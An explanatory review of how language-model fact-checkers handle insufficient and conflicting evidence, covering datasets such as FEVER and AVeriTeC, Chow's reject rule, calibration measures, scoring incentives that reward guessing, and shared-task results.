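# How language model fact-checkers handle insufficient and conflicting evidence

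## What a claim verifier decides and which verdicts it can give

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge factual statements against written evidence. The statement may come from a speech, a social media post or another program's output, and the evidence from an encyclopedia, a news archive or the open web. A claim verifier is a language model, or a system built on one, that reads a claim together with some evidence and returns a verdict. Two possible verdicts, supported and refuted, are directional, meaning that they are for or against the claim. The verifier gives a non-directional verdict when the evidence is too thin or conflicting.

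### From claim to verdict

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pipeline in four stages. A system first picks out claims that are specific enough to check and important enough to be worth checking. It then searches its sources for relevant passages, assigns a verdict based on what it finds, and sometimes writes a justification. Earlier systems used a separate trained component for each stage, but one language model can now run nearly the whole pipeline. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), for example, the model being tested splits a complex claim into sub-claims, gathers and summarises evidence, and then produces the reasons and the verdict.

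*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes the middle of such a pipeline in more detail. Each search returns at most 40 candidate passages, and no more than eight of them go into the packet that the judge (the model that gives the verdict) may read. Besides the verdict, the judge's reply has fields for whether each passage supports or refutes the claim, how confident the judge is of that, which passages it relies on, how much of the claim the evidence covers, and why. An ordinary program then compares these fields with one another and may replace the verdict.

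A verdict therefore describes how a claim relates to the passages the search retrieved. "Supported" means that those passages support the claim. The claim may still be false if the passages are inaccurate or the search missed evidence against it.

### Where the labels come from

The three-way choice goes back to *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), which presented a new dataset because existing verification datasets were too small. Annotators wrote claims from sentences in the opening sections of popular Wikipedia pages, then altered many of them, for example by negating them or swapping one name for another. Annotators who did not know the source sentence labelled the resulting 185,445 claims supported, refuted or "not enough info". The third label was for claims that no amount of information in Wikipedia could support or refute. In practice it also reflected limited effort, because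 annotators were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim.

FEVER's claims labelled NotEnoughInfo come with no evidence. To train a classifier on them, Thorne and colleagues had to supply either a sentence from the page nearest to the claim or a random sentence from Wikipedia. A random sentence is easy to recognise as insufficient, but evidence that is on topic and almost settles the claim is probably much harder.

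VitaminC contains many cases of that harder kind, although Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, built it to address a different problem. Classifiers could do surprisingly well on FEVER without looking at the evidence, because the wording of a claim often revealed its label. Schuster and colleagues therefore used Wikipedia's edit history to pair each claim with two nearly identical pieces of evidence that call for different verdicts. One edit raised the sales of Toyota's Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so the old sentence supports a claim of sales below 5 million and the new one refutes it. Where an edit added or removed a fact without contradicting anything, one version neither supported nor refuted the claim, and the claim paired with that version was labeled not-enough-info. About 69,000 of the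 dataset's nearly 490,000 claim-evidence pairs have this label. A classifier trained on FEVER alone changed its verdict on only 56% of the contrasting cases, and adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86%.

Neither dataset has a label for conflicting evidence, but CLIMATE-FEVER, a 2020 collection of 1,535 real claims about climate change, does. According to *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), CLIMATE-FEVER's creators attached five Wikipedia statements to each claim and marked the claim as disputed if some statements supported it and others refuted it.

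*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) added a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", to general fact-checking. Its dataset contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had already investigated, and annotators rebuilt each investigation as questions with answers from the web. The fourth label applies when sources disagree, or when a claim is technically true but misleads by leaving something out. The guidelines give the example of a politician who has never lost an election but has only ever run unopposed. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a competition that used the dataset, includes a real example, the claim that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions fell between 2007 and 2017, but rose by an estimated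 3.4% in 2018.

Verdicts of insufficient or conflicting evidence are rare in AVeriTeC, mainly because journalists tend to pick claims that turn out to be false. The competition added the claims in the last row of the table, bringing the total to 5,783.

| Split | Claims | Supported | Refuted | Conflicting | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3,068 | 27.6% | 56.8% | 6.4% | 9.2% |
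| Development | 500 | 24.4% | 61.0% | 7.6% | 7.0% |
| Test (2023) | 1,000 | 25.5% | 62.0% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Test (added 2024) | 1,215 | 17.3% | 66.5% | 4.1% | 12.1% |

The development split, which researchers often use for testing, has only 38 claims with conflicting evidence and 35 with not enough evidence, so any rate measured on either group is imprecise.

These labels are also limited by how far people agree on them. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a second group of annotators redo 100 claims and report a kappa of 0.619. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and with four labels this value corresponds to the same verdict on roughly 71% of claims. Schlichtkrull and colleagues used a variant of kappa suited to unbalanced classes, but on Fleiss' kappa, the variant reported for FEVER, AVeriTeC scores 0.503 and FEVER 0.6841. The AVeriTeC scores also cover only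 a filtered set, because the procedure discarded any claim on which annotators still disagreed after a second round. Xu (2026) points out in *Cherry-pick Override*, a study of how language models use the two withheld verdicts, that nobody has published agreement for each verdict separately. A sample of 100 would contain six or seven claims with conflicting evidence, too few to show how reliable that label is.

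Labels with almost the same name can also follow different rules. The FEVER and AVeriTeC guidelines both discuss the claim that Shakira is Canadian, given evidence that she is Colombian. FEVER's annotators were to answer "not enough info", since a person can hold two citizenships. AVeriTeC's annotators could answer "refuted", on the grounds that so much is known about her that a Canadian connection would have turned up. Developers now have to decide the same question when they write prompts for language models. The prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, is even stricter than FEVER's guidelines. It allows "refuted" only when the evidence explicitly contradicts the claim, and requires "insufficient" when the evidence doesn't address it.

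### One claim, four sets of evidence

Suppose the claim is that more people rode the Aldmere tram in 2023 than in 2022. (The town is invented.)

The verifier retrieves the operator's annual report, which lists 4.1 million journeys in 2022 and 4.6 million in 2023, so the verdict is "supported". If the two figures were reversed, the verdict would be "refuted".

Now suppose the search finds only the 2023 figure and a newspaper article about a new tram stop. Both are about the Aldmere tram, but the figure to compare with 2023 is missing. The correct verdict is "not enough evidence", even if it seems plausible that the new stop brought new passengers.

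In the last case, the operator's ticket records show a rise from 4.1 to 4.6 million, while the city's door sensors show a fall from 4.5 to 4.3 million. Both sources cover both years, and the packet gives no reason to prefer either, so the correct verdict is conflicting evidence. Under AVeriTeC's rules, the same verdict applies if the ticket figures are undisputed but the claim presents the rise as a sign of growing popularity, and a second document shows that the line was closed for five months of 2022.

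One supporting passage and one refuting passage are not enough to make the evidence conflicting. The first AVeriTeC baseline gave a conflicting verdict whenever one answer supported the claim and another refuted it. Only about 10% of these verdicts were correct, even with the annotators' own evidence. The errors often occurred because the classifier mistook harmless context for refutation.

For Xu, the important difference between the two withheld verdicts is the remedy. When evidence is insufficient, a better search can supply what is missing, and a directional verdict may then become correct. When evidence conflicts, Xu argues that more retrieval does not help because the model already has both sides. This is true of the evidence in the packet but slightly overstated in general, because new evidence can resolve a conflict. A maintenance log showing that the tram's door sensors were broken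 in 2023 would resolve the Aldmere conflict, and Xu allows elsewhere that source quality, dates or additional evidence can justify taking a side. Still, a verifier that gives a one-sided verdict on two-sided evidence has misjudged material it already had, and a longer search does not correct that.

Research on question answering also distinguishes missing evidence from conflicting evidence. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models decline to answer from defective documents. It requires one kind of refusal when a needed fact is missing, such as the name of a chief executive, and another when the document gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. A system with FEVER's three labels cannot express this difference, so when Pavlíček and colleagues ran a four-verdict judge on FEVER claims, they had to score "conflicting" as "not enough information".

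### Three ways to end without a side

The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as refusing to answer a query, with behaviour ranging from saying "I don't know" to presenting several perspectives without preferring one. That range is too wide for a verifier because it covers responses with quite different causes.

A judge that returns the label "not enough evidence" has given an answer about the evidence packet, and that answer can be correct or incorrect, just as "refuted" can.

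A refusal provides no such information. The model may decline because the subject seems sensitive, or it may return nothing. In Xu's experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to judge one claim labelled conflicting and produced no text. Xu counted this as a withheld verdict to avoid exaggerating how often the model took sides. Pavlíček and colleagues treat replies that break the required format as failures, not abstentions, so the same empty reply would have counted against the model in their study.

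In the remaining case, the judge reaches a directional verdict, for or against the claim, and another component overrides it. The simplest version uses a confidence threshold. Xu's test controller averages the confidence that three models report and, if the average is too low, blocks their directional verdict and records "no-commit". Xu describes this as a routing state, which sends the claim to a person or to another search, and not as a finding about the evidence. Other systems do not distinguish between a routing state and a finding. In the pipeline of Pavlíček and colleagues, a directional verdict stands only if the judge has marked at least one passage as pointing the same way with a confidence of 0.6 or more. If that check or one of several others fails, the program replaces the verdict with "not enough information".

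In one of their examples, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The search found the sentence that says the holiday honours those contributions. The judge model reasoned that the claim was refuted and marked the passage as refuting, but then entered "supported" in the verdict field. Since no passage supported the claim, the program changed the verdict to "not enough information". A reader of the output would conclude that the search had found too little evidence, although it had found enough and the model had interpreted it correctly.

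Such cases are common enough to distort a count. Among 293 claims, Pavlíček and colleagues found 33 where the system's final verdict was "not enough information" even though the packet contained all the reference evidence and that evidence settled the claim. The judge chose that label in 15 of them, and the program's rules replaced the judge's verdict with it in the other 18. Low confidence was only one possible reason for a replacement. Eight of the 18 came from a check on claims that report what someone said.

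### Unsettled evidence, an ignorant model and an open question

A verdict of "not enough evidence" describes the evidence the verifier was given, which may settle nothing even when the model knows the claim is true. If the ridership figures for both years were in its training data, a verifier given the incomplete Aldmere packet might answer "supported" and be right about the tram, but the answer would still be wrong as a reading of the packet. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes that models are often right without sufficient context because they answer from memory, so it does not treat a directional verdict given without evidence as a clear error. VitaminC is stricter. Its annotators rewrote Wikipedia sentences to state falsehoods, and the verdict is expected to follow the rewritten sentence whatever the model had learned before.

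Conversely, the packet sometimes settles the claim but the model cannot work out how, perhaps because it fails to divide one figure by another. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) emphasizes the difference between insufficient context and a model that cannot use the context it has. More documents may fix insufficient context, but they won't help a model that cannot do the division.

Finally, some questions have no definitive answer. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023) calls them known unknowns, and the survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) lists several datasets of them, with questions about the future, philosophical disputes and matters on which there is no scientific consensus. Fact-checking datasets contain few such questions. AVeriTeC's annotators removed predictions and opinions, and could settle on a verdict for the remaining claims if they hadn't found enough evidence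 after ten minutes of searching. One example is the claim that Kenya's curfew during the Covid-19 pandemic was the country's first nationwide curfew since independence. The annotators found no record of an earlier one, but such a record might exist on paper and not online, so the guidelines prescribe "not enough evidence", even though a historian in Nairobi may well know the answer.

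## When withholding a verdict is the better decision

AVeriTeC's guidelines told annotators when to give up on a claim, but people who run a verifier must decide this themselves. They must compare the harm of a wrong verdict with the harm of giving no verdict, which leaves a reader without an answer or a colleague with more work. A rule from early pattern recognition research makes this comparison exact.

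### Chow's rule

Xu traces the rule to C. K. Chow, who proposed it in 1957 for character recognition. Suppose a correct verdict costs nothing, a wrong verdict costs 1, and withholding costs c, a number between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability that the leading verdict, the one the verifier considers most likely, is correct. Committing to that verdict goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Withholding costs c in every case. The verifier should therefore commit when 1 − p is at most c, or in other words when

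p ≥ 1 − c.

At exact equality the two choices cost the same and, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) points out, either is optimal.

Suppose an editor thinks that one wrong verdict in print is as bad as five claims passed to a colleague. Then c is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8. If a claim can only be supported or refuted, the verifier should answer "supported" when the probability of support is above 0.8, answer "refuted" when it is below 0.2, and withhold in between. At 0.7, answering "supported" on a hundred claims would produce about 30 wrong verdicts, while withholding on all of them would be as bad as 20. At 0.9, answering would produce only about 10, so it is better than withholding. The verifier doesn't need the exact probability as long as it knows which side of the threshold the probability is on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*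 (2020) gives the example of 0.88 and 0.96, which lead to the same decision.

In practice, one kind of error is often worse than another. The general rule is to choose the verdict with the lowest expected loss, and to withhold if even that loss is above c, the loss from withholding. Suppose that c is 0.2, that calling a true claim refuted has a loss of 3 because it accuses somebody of a falsehood, and that calling a false claim supported has a loss of 1. If the claim has a 30% chance of being true, "refuted" has an expected loss of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and "supported" has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. "Supported" has the lower expected loss even though it is less likely to be correct, but withholding is better than either verdict because 0.7 is still far above 0.2.

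In claim verification, p can be the probability that the claim is true or the probability that a label fits the packet. Given the incomplete Aldmere packet, a verifier might reasonably assign a 70% probability to ridership having risen. If the penalty for withholding is 0.4, Chow's rule then selects "supported", although the correct label for the packet is "not enough evidence". A verifier that spreads its probability over the four labels avoids this problem. It may put 0.9 on "not enough evidence" and return that label, and under Chow's rule it withholds a verdict only when no label reaches the threshold. Xu observes that work on selective prediction (the study of classifiers that may decline to answer) often has a single reject option for all these cases.

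### Measuring a verifier that may withhold

Accuracy alone poorly describes a verifier that sometimes declines to give a verdict. Two measures describe it better: the answer rate (the share of claims that receive a directional verdict) and the selective error (the share of those verdicts that are wrong). Papers on selective prediction call these coverage and selective risk.

The same measures apply to question answering. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is better, but it answered 97% of the questions with a selective error of 79%, while GPT-5-mini answered 37% with a selective error of 57%.

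Declining more often does not always make a fact-checker's remaining verdicts more accurate. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, a 9-billion-parameter judge was right on 186 of 300 claims, while a 27-billion-parameter judge from the same family was right on only 156. The larger judge declined far more often but was no more accurate when it did decide.

Most verifiers can trade one number against the other by changing the confidence they require. Take a verifier that has given a directional verdict on twenty claims, each with a stated confidence:

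| Stated confidence | Claims | Correct | Answer rate with this as the minimum | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 75% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 100% | 30% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective error against answer rate. A good verifier's curve stays low until the answer rate is high. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, plot accuracy instead of error. They discard the least confident answers step by step, record the accuracy of those that remain, and use the area under the resulting curve as a score.

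The curve depends only on the order of the confidences, so it would not change if the verifier in the table halved every number. But under Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8, the verifier would then withhold a verdict on all twenty claims, because its highest confidence would be 0.45. So the rule also needs calibration, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the verifier is right. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast.

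Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when claims are grouped by stated confidence, weighted by the size of each group. In the table, the gap is 0 at a confidence of 0.9, 0.2 at 0.8 (where 60% were correct) and 0.2 at 0.6 (where 40% were correct). The weighted average is 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.10.

The Brier score is the average, across claims, of the squared difference between the confidence in a verdict and its outcome, which is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.9, a correct verdict adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. The total for the twenty claims is 3.70, so the score is 0.185. Lower is better on both measures.

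A verifier can be perfectly calibrated and still give confidence scores that don't help decide which verdicts to withhold. Suppose another verifier gives the same 20 verdicts, 14 of them correct, but states a confidence of 0.7 every time. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is the same for correct and incorrect verdicts, and its Brier score is worse, at 0.21. Kalai and colleagues give a more extreme case, a model that is perfectly calibrated because it is always wrong and always states 0% confidence.

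Wang and colleagues found the same disagreement among real models when they compared ten on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, and a different model scored best on each measure. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest calibration error (0.474), GPT-5-nano the lowest Brier score (0.332) and Gemini 3 Flash the largest area under the accuracy curve (0.533, against 0.178 for GPT-5-nano). GPT-5-nano probably had the lowest Brier score because its stated confidence was lower, averaging 51% compared with 89% for Gemini.

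### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

If models commit themselves more often than Chow's rule allows, one explanation is that their tests reward them for it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, begin with how a model first learns from text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, and a model that has seen them once or never will get many wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit its uncertainty, but often doesn't, and the second half of their argument explains why.

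Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model whose best guess has a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1 if it guesses and 0 if it abstains. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right, even 1%. In Chow's terms, such a test penalizes withholding as much as an error, so c is 1 and the threshold is zero.

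Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave a little. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by such scores, so a technique that makes a model more careful can appear to make it worse. The 2026 version of the paper, published in *Nature*, demonstrates this with four leading models. As a safeguard, each model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four, but it also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the prompt was changed to give half a point for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard improved every model's score. Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55 on a scale where an error loses a point and an abstention earns nothing.

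The proposed remedy is to choose a threshold t, deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error, give nothing for abstaining, and put all this in the question. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t.

With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) If a verifier is 60% sure of "refuted", giving that verdict has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points. Withholding scores 0, so the verifier should withhold. Over a hundred such claims, giving the verdict would lose 60 points on average, while scoring by accuracy alone would award 60. If the verifier is 80% sure, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so it should give the verdict.

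Awarding 0.75 points for an abstention creates the same incentive without penalties, because the less certain verifier expects only 0.6 points from guessing. This is Chow's rule with c = 0.25. Several school examinations have already used penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the model should be told the penalty, so that the same model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it is not. They concede that users rarely state a threshold.

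### Does the argument carry over to verifiers?

Outsiders can't see which rewards were used to train a commercial model, but researchers have tested different rewards on smaller models. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same models under two reward schemes. The two-way scheme gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, and abstention soon fell to nearly zero. The three-way scheme gave 0 for an abstention, so answering earns more on average than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 50%. The training method compares several sampled answers to the same question. When none of them is correct, the two-way scheme gives an honest "I don't know" and an invented answer the same score, so training doesn't favor the honest one.

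Given retrieved documents, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters got an average of 52.2% of questions right and 47.7% wrong across four question sets after two-way training. After three-way training, it got 44.4% right and 18.8% wrong. Accuracy fell by about eight points, while selective error, the share of its answers that were wrong, fell from 48% to about 30%.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, changed the training questions instead. Ordinary reinforcement training on competition mathematics could cut a model's refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80%. When they replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which "I don't know" counted as correct, the Llama model's refusal rate on such problems rose from 0 to 75%. Accuracy on ordinary problems usually fell by a few points. The smallest of their four models,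 with 1.5 billion parameters, barely changed.

Comparisons of finished models suggest the same thing. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that two models trained for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. That kind of training changes more than the reward, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

Xu predicts that verifiers will under-use both withheld verdicts, the one for missing evidence and the one for conflicting evidence. This prediction needs qualifying for datasets such as AVeriTeC, where "not enough evidence" is the correct answer to some claims and earns a full point. When a verifier assigns the highest probability to this label, it maximises its accuracy by choosing it, so the proof that guessing is always the better strategy does not apply. Training a verifier on such data is closer to the mixed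 training of Shi and colleagues.

Scoring by accuracy still favours choosing "supported" or "refuted" in doubtful cases, because few claims have a label that withholds a verdict. A program that answered "refuted" to everything would score 62% on AVeriTeC's 2023 test claims. Suppose a verifier gives a claim a 40% chance of being "refuted", 35% of "not enough evidence" and 25% of "supported". Answering "refuted" would maximise accuracy but be wrong in 60% of such cases, and accuracy penalises a false "refuted" no more than an unnecessary "not enough evidence". If a label needed a probability of at least 75%, none would qualify and the claim would go to a person. General-purpose models also carry over tendencies from training on other tasks, most of which probably had no label for insufficient evidence.

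None of these experiments tested a verifier. Xu makes the prediction without testing it, and the other studies used factual questions or mathematics. Training one verifier under several scoring rules and counting its withheld verdicts would largely settle whether the rule affects abstention. The incentive argument also does not explain why the 27-billion-parameter judge declined more often than the smaller model in its family, with no benefit.

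Telling a model the scoring rule is also probably not enough. The four models in the *Nature* paper abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below the zero that a model would get by never answering. Wang and colleagues varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and found that models barely changed their behavior, even though a penalty of 100 calls for more than 99% confidence. The prompts may account for part of the difference, since Wang and colleagues stated a penalty, while Kalai and colleagues stated a reward for abstaining and spelled out the threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained more when it was less confident, but a one-point rise in confidence offset a rise of only about two thirds of a point in the stated threshold.

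In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested four small open models, each at three training stages, on short factual questions. Adding a prompt line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but the rate fell slightly, by less than one point. Without the line, one model treated up to 40% of the questions inconsistently, for instance by declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a stricter one. Prompts for fact-checking models nearly always list "not enough evidence" as a permitted answer. If these models behave like the ones Moon tested, a high rate of withheld verdicts may result more from that option than from weighing the evidence.

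The alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model, in ordinary code. Wang and colleagues did this with the models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, it raised GPT-5-mini's score under high penalties, rescaled to allow for their size, from −0.54 to −0.09, a large gain but still slightly worse than never answering. Moon first corrected the confidence scores using questions with known answers. The threshold then worked well on similar questions, but it could again do worse than never answering when the correction came from one set of trivia questions and the test from another. An external threshold therefore works only as well as the confidence scores are calibrated. A later section covers calibration measurements for verifiers.

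### Ignorance and conflict at the same 50%

Even a perfectly calibrated probability does not show how much evidence lies behind it. If one report says that ridership on the Aldmere tram rose and an equally reliable one says that it fell, the probability of a rise is 50%. It is still 50% if fifty such reports say that it rose and fifty say that it fell. With c at 0.2, the verifier should withhold a verdict in both cases under Chow's rule, although another search is much more likely to help in the first. One more report of a rise would increase the share of reports in favour from 50% to about 67% in the first case, but only to about 50.5% in the second.

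A verifier's confidence can also be high when the evidence conflicts. Xu describes the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted the claim for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The dataset labeled the evidence as conflicting, but a panel of three models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, which would pass almost any threshold.

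The simplest repair is to keep the counts of reports for and against a claim. Subjective logic, a calculus that the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, turns r reports in favour and s against into three numbers that add up to 1. Belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2), and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). The 2 is a conventional weight for knowing nothing. If the claim was as likely as not to begin with, its ordinary probability is the belief plus half of the uncertainty.

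| Reports for and against | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 8 and 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

High uncertainty suggests "not enough evidence", and substantial belief and disbelief together suggest conflicting evidence, but someone still has to set the thresholds for "high" and "substantial".

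Dempster-Shafer theory also separates insufficient evidence from conflicting evidence, but by a different method. It distributes a total weight of 1 over "true", "false" and "either", where "either" holds the weight that the evidence leaves undecided. With no evidence, all the weight is on "either". If a source trusted at 90% says the claim is true, 0.9 goes on "true" and 0.1 stays on "either". If an equally trusted source says the claim is false, it puts 0.9 on "false" and 0.1 on "either". Combining the two sources means multiplying their weights, which puts 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on the impossible combination of true and false. This figure measures the conflict. Dempster's rule then discards it and scales up the remaining weights to total 1, which leaves about 0.47 on each side and 0.05 on "either". A verifier that needs to report conflict has to save the 0.81 before this step.

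The rescaling can also give absurd results. In an example by Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure of meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion, and each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Dempster's rule assigns a belief of 100% to the tumour, because it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor ruled out.

These methods also need more input than a single confidence score. A person or model must judge whether each passage supports the claim, refutes it, or does neither. The first AVeriTeC baseline failed at this step when it mistook harmless context for refutation. Each source also needs a reliability weight. The standard formulas assume that reports are independent, so fifty newspapers that reprint one agency story must count as one report. If an interested party chose the reports, even correct counts will mislead. The calculations need little computation when a claim is either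 true or false, but Dempster-Shafer theory can assign weight to any set of possible answers, and ten answers already form 1,023 non-empty sets.

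## True-or-false verdicts on insufficient evidence

A verifier overcommits when it answers "supported" or "refuted" although the evidence justifies neither. How often this happens depends heavily on the kind of evidence. In tests from November 2026, one small language model gave one of these verdicts on at most one claim in 39 when its evidence was unrelated to the claim, and on about three claims in four when it could draw on all of Wikipedia.

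### Three competitions

The broadest record comes from three competitions in which research teams ran fact-checking systems on hidden test claims. Schlichtkrull and colleagues ran the first in 2024, with 21 teams. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes the second, which limited its seven teams to open models on a single graphics card. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, where each claim came with images and the leading teams used commercial models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

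A system got credit for a claim only if its verdict was right and it had found enough of the annotators' evidence. The table shows average scores across systems, on a scale from 0 to 1, grouped by the claim's correct label.

| Competition | Supported | Refuted | Conflicting | Not enough evidence | Best on not enough evidence | Claims with that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.31 | about 210 |
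| 2025 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 42 |
| 2026 (text and images) | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 21 |

The scoring changed between years, so the rows are hard to compare, but the gap within each row is wide. Newer models did not close it. The 2026 winner, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored zero on the 21 claims labelled "not enough evidence". The organisers' baseline, which finished last overall, scored highest on them. With so few claims, a single verdict moves the score by about 0.05, so the order of the systems on these claims means little.

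These scores don't measure how often systems overcommit. A system that correctly withheld a verdict still got no credit if it had missed the annotators' evidence. Some teams had also removed the two rare labels from their systems. One team explained in 2024 that its model chose those labels too often, which is the opposite of overcommitment. Removing them made its score on both zero by design. Dropping the labels had little effect on overall scores, since only about 6% of the 2025 test claims had either one.

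In a smaller exercise in the first two competitions, participants read evidence that other teams' systems had retrieved and decided which verdict it justified. In 2024 they judged 68 sets of evidence insufficient, but the systems had given a true-or-false verdict on 72% of them, usually "refuted". In 2025 the share was 70%, based on a few dozen sets. When participants thought the evidence settled the claim, the systems had withheld a verdict in fewer than one case in ten. By the participants' judgment, then, the systems were much more likely to give an unjustified verdict than to withhold a justified one. It is unclear from these figures how much of this came from the models and how much from teams that had dropped or discouraged the rare labels.

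### Deleting part of the evidence

To measure this tendency, researchers need evidence they know is insufficient, and the result depends on how they produce it. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) makes this point about fact-checking datasets in general. Most studies don't question their insufficient examples, although how those examples were built limits what researchers can conclude a verifier has learned from them. For example, a classifier trained on FEVER's random sentences may have learned only to recognise a change of subject.

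Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, started with evidence that was sufficient to settle a claim and used a program to delete part of it. The program removed either a whole sentence or an optional part of one, such as a date, a number, an adjective or a subordinate clause, so that the remaining text was still grammatical. Human annotators then judged whether the remaining evidence was enough to settle the claim. One claim is that Arthur Jeffrey Dempster discovered uranium-235 in 2005, and the evidence is a sentence that dates his discovery to 1935. Without "in 1935", the sentence still names the right man and isotope but no longer refutes the claim.

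Atanasova and colleagues tested three classifiers, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on evidence with a piece removed. They had trained the classifiers on FEVER, VitaminC and a third dataset whose claims require several sentences of evidence. The classifiers labeled the evidence insufficient in 63% of cases when the missing piece was a date, but in only 21% when it was an adverb. This is likely because deleting an adverb leaves nearly all the words the claim and evidence share, and earlier work had shown that such classifiers rely heavily on shared words.

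When Atanasova and colleagues added altered evidence to the training data, F1 for detecting missing information rose by up to 17.8 points. F1 combines the share of gaps a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Ordinary fact-checking scores rose by at most 2.6 points. The difference suggests that ordinary test sets contain few cases where the evidence falls just short, so a verifier can score well on them without being able to recognize such cases.

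The percentages are out of date because these classifiers are far smaller than today's language models and learned the task from labelled examples, whereas a current model mostly works from written instructions. The method is now more useful than the results because it compares two versions of the evidence that differ in one known respect, a control that naturally retrieved evidence lacks.

### Documents that are on the subject but do not answer

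A search often returns several documents about the right person or event, none of which contains the fact in question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this situation in question answering. They call a context sufficient if it allows some plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

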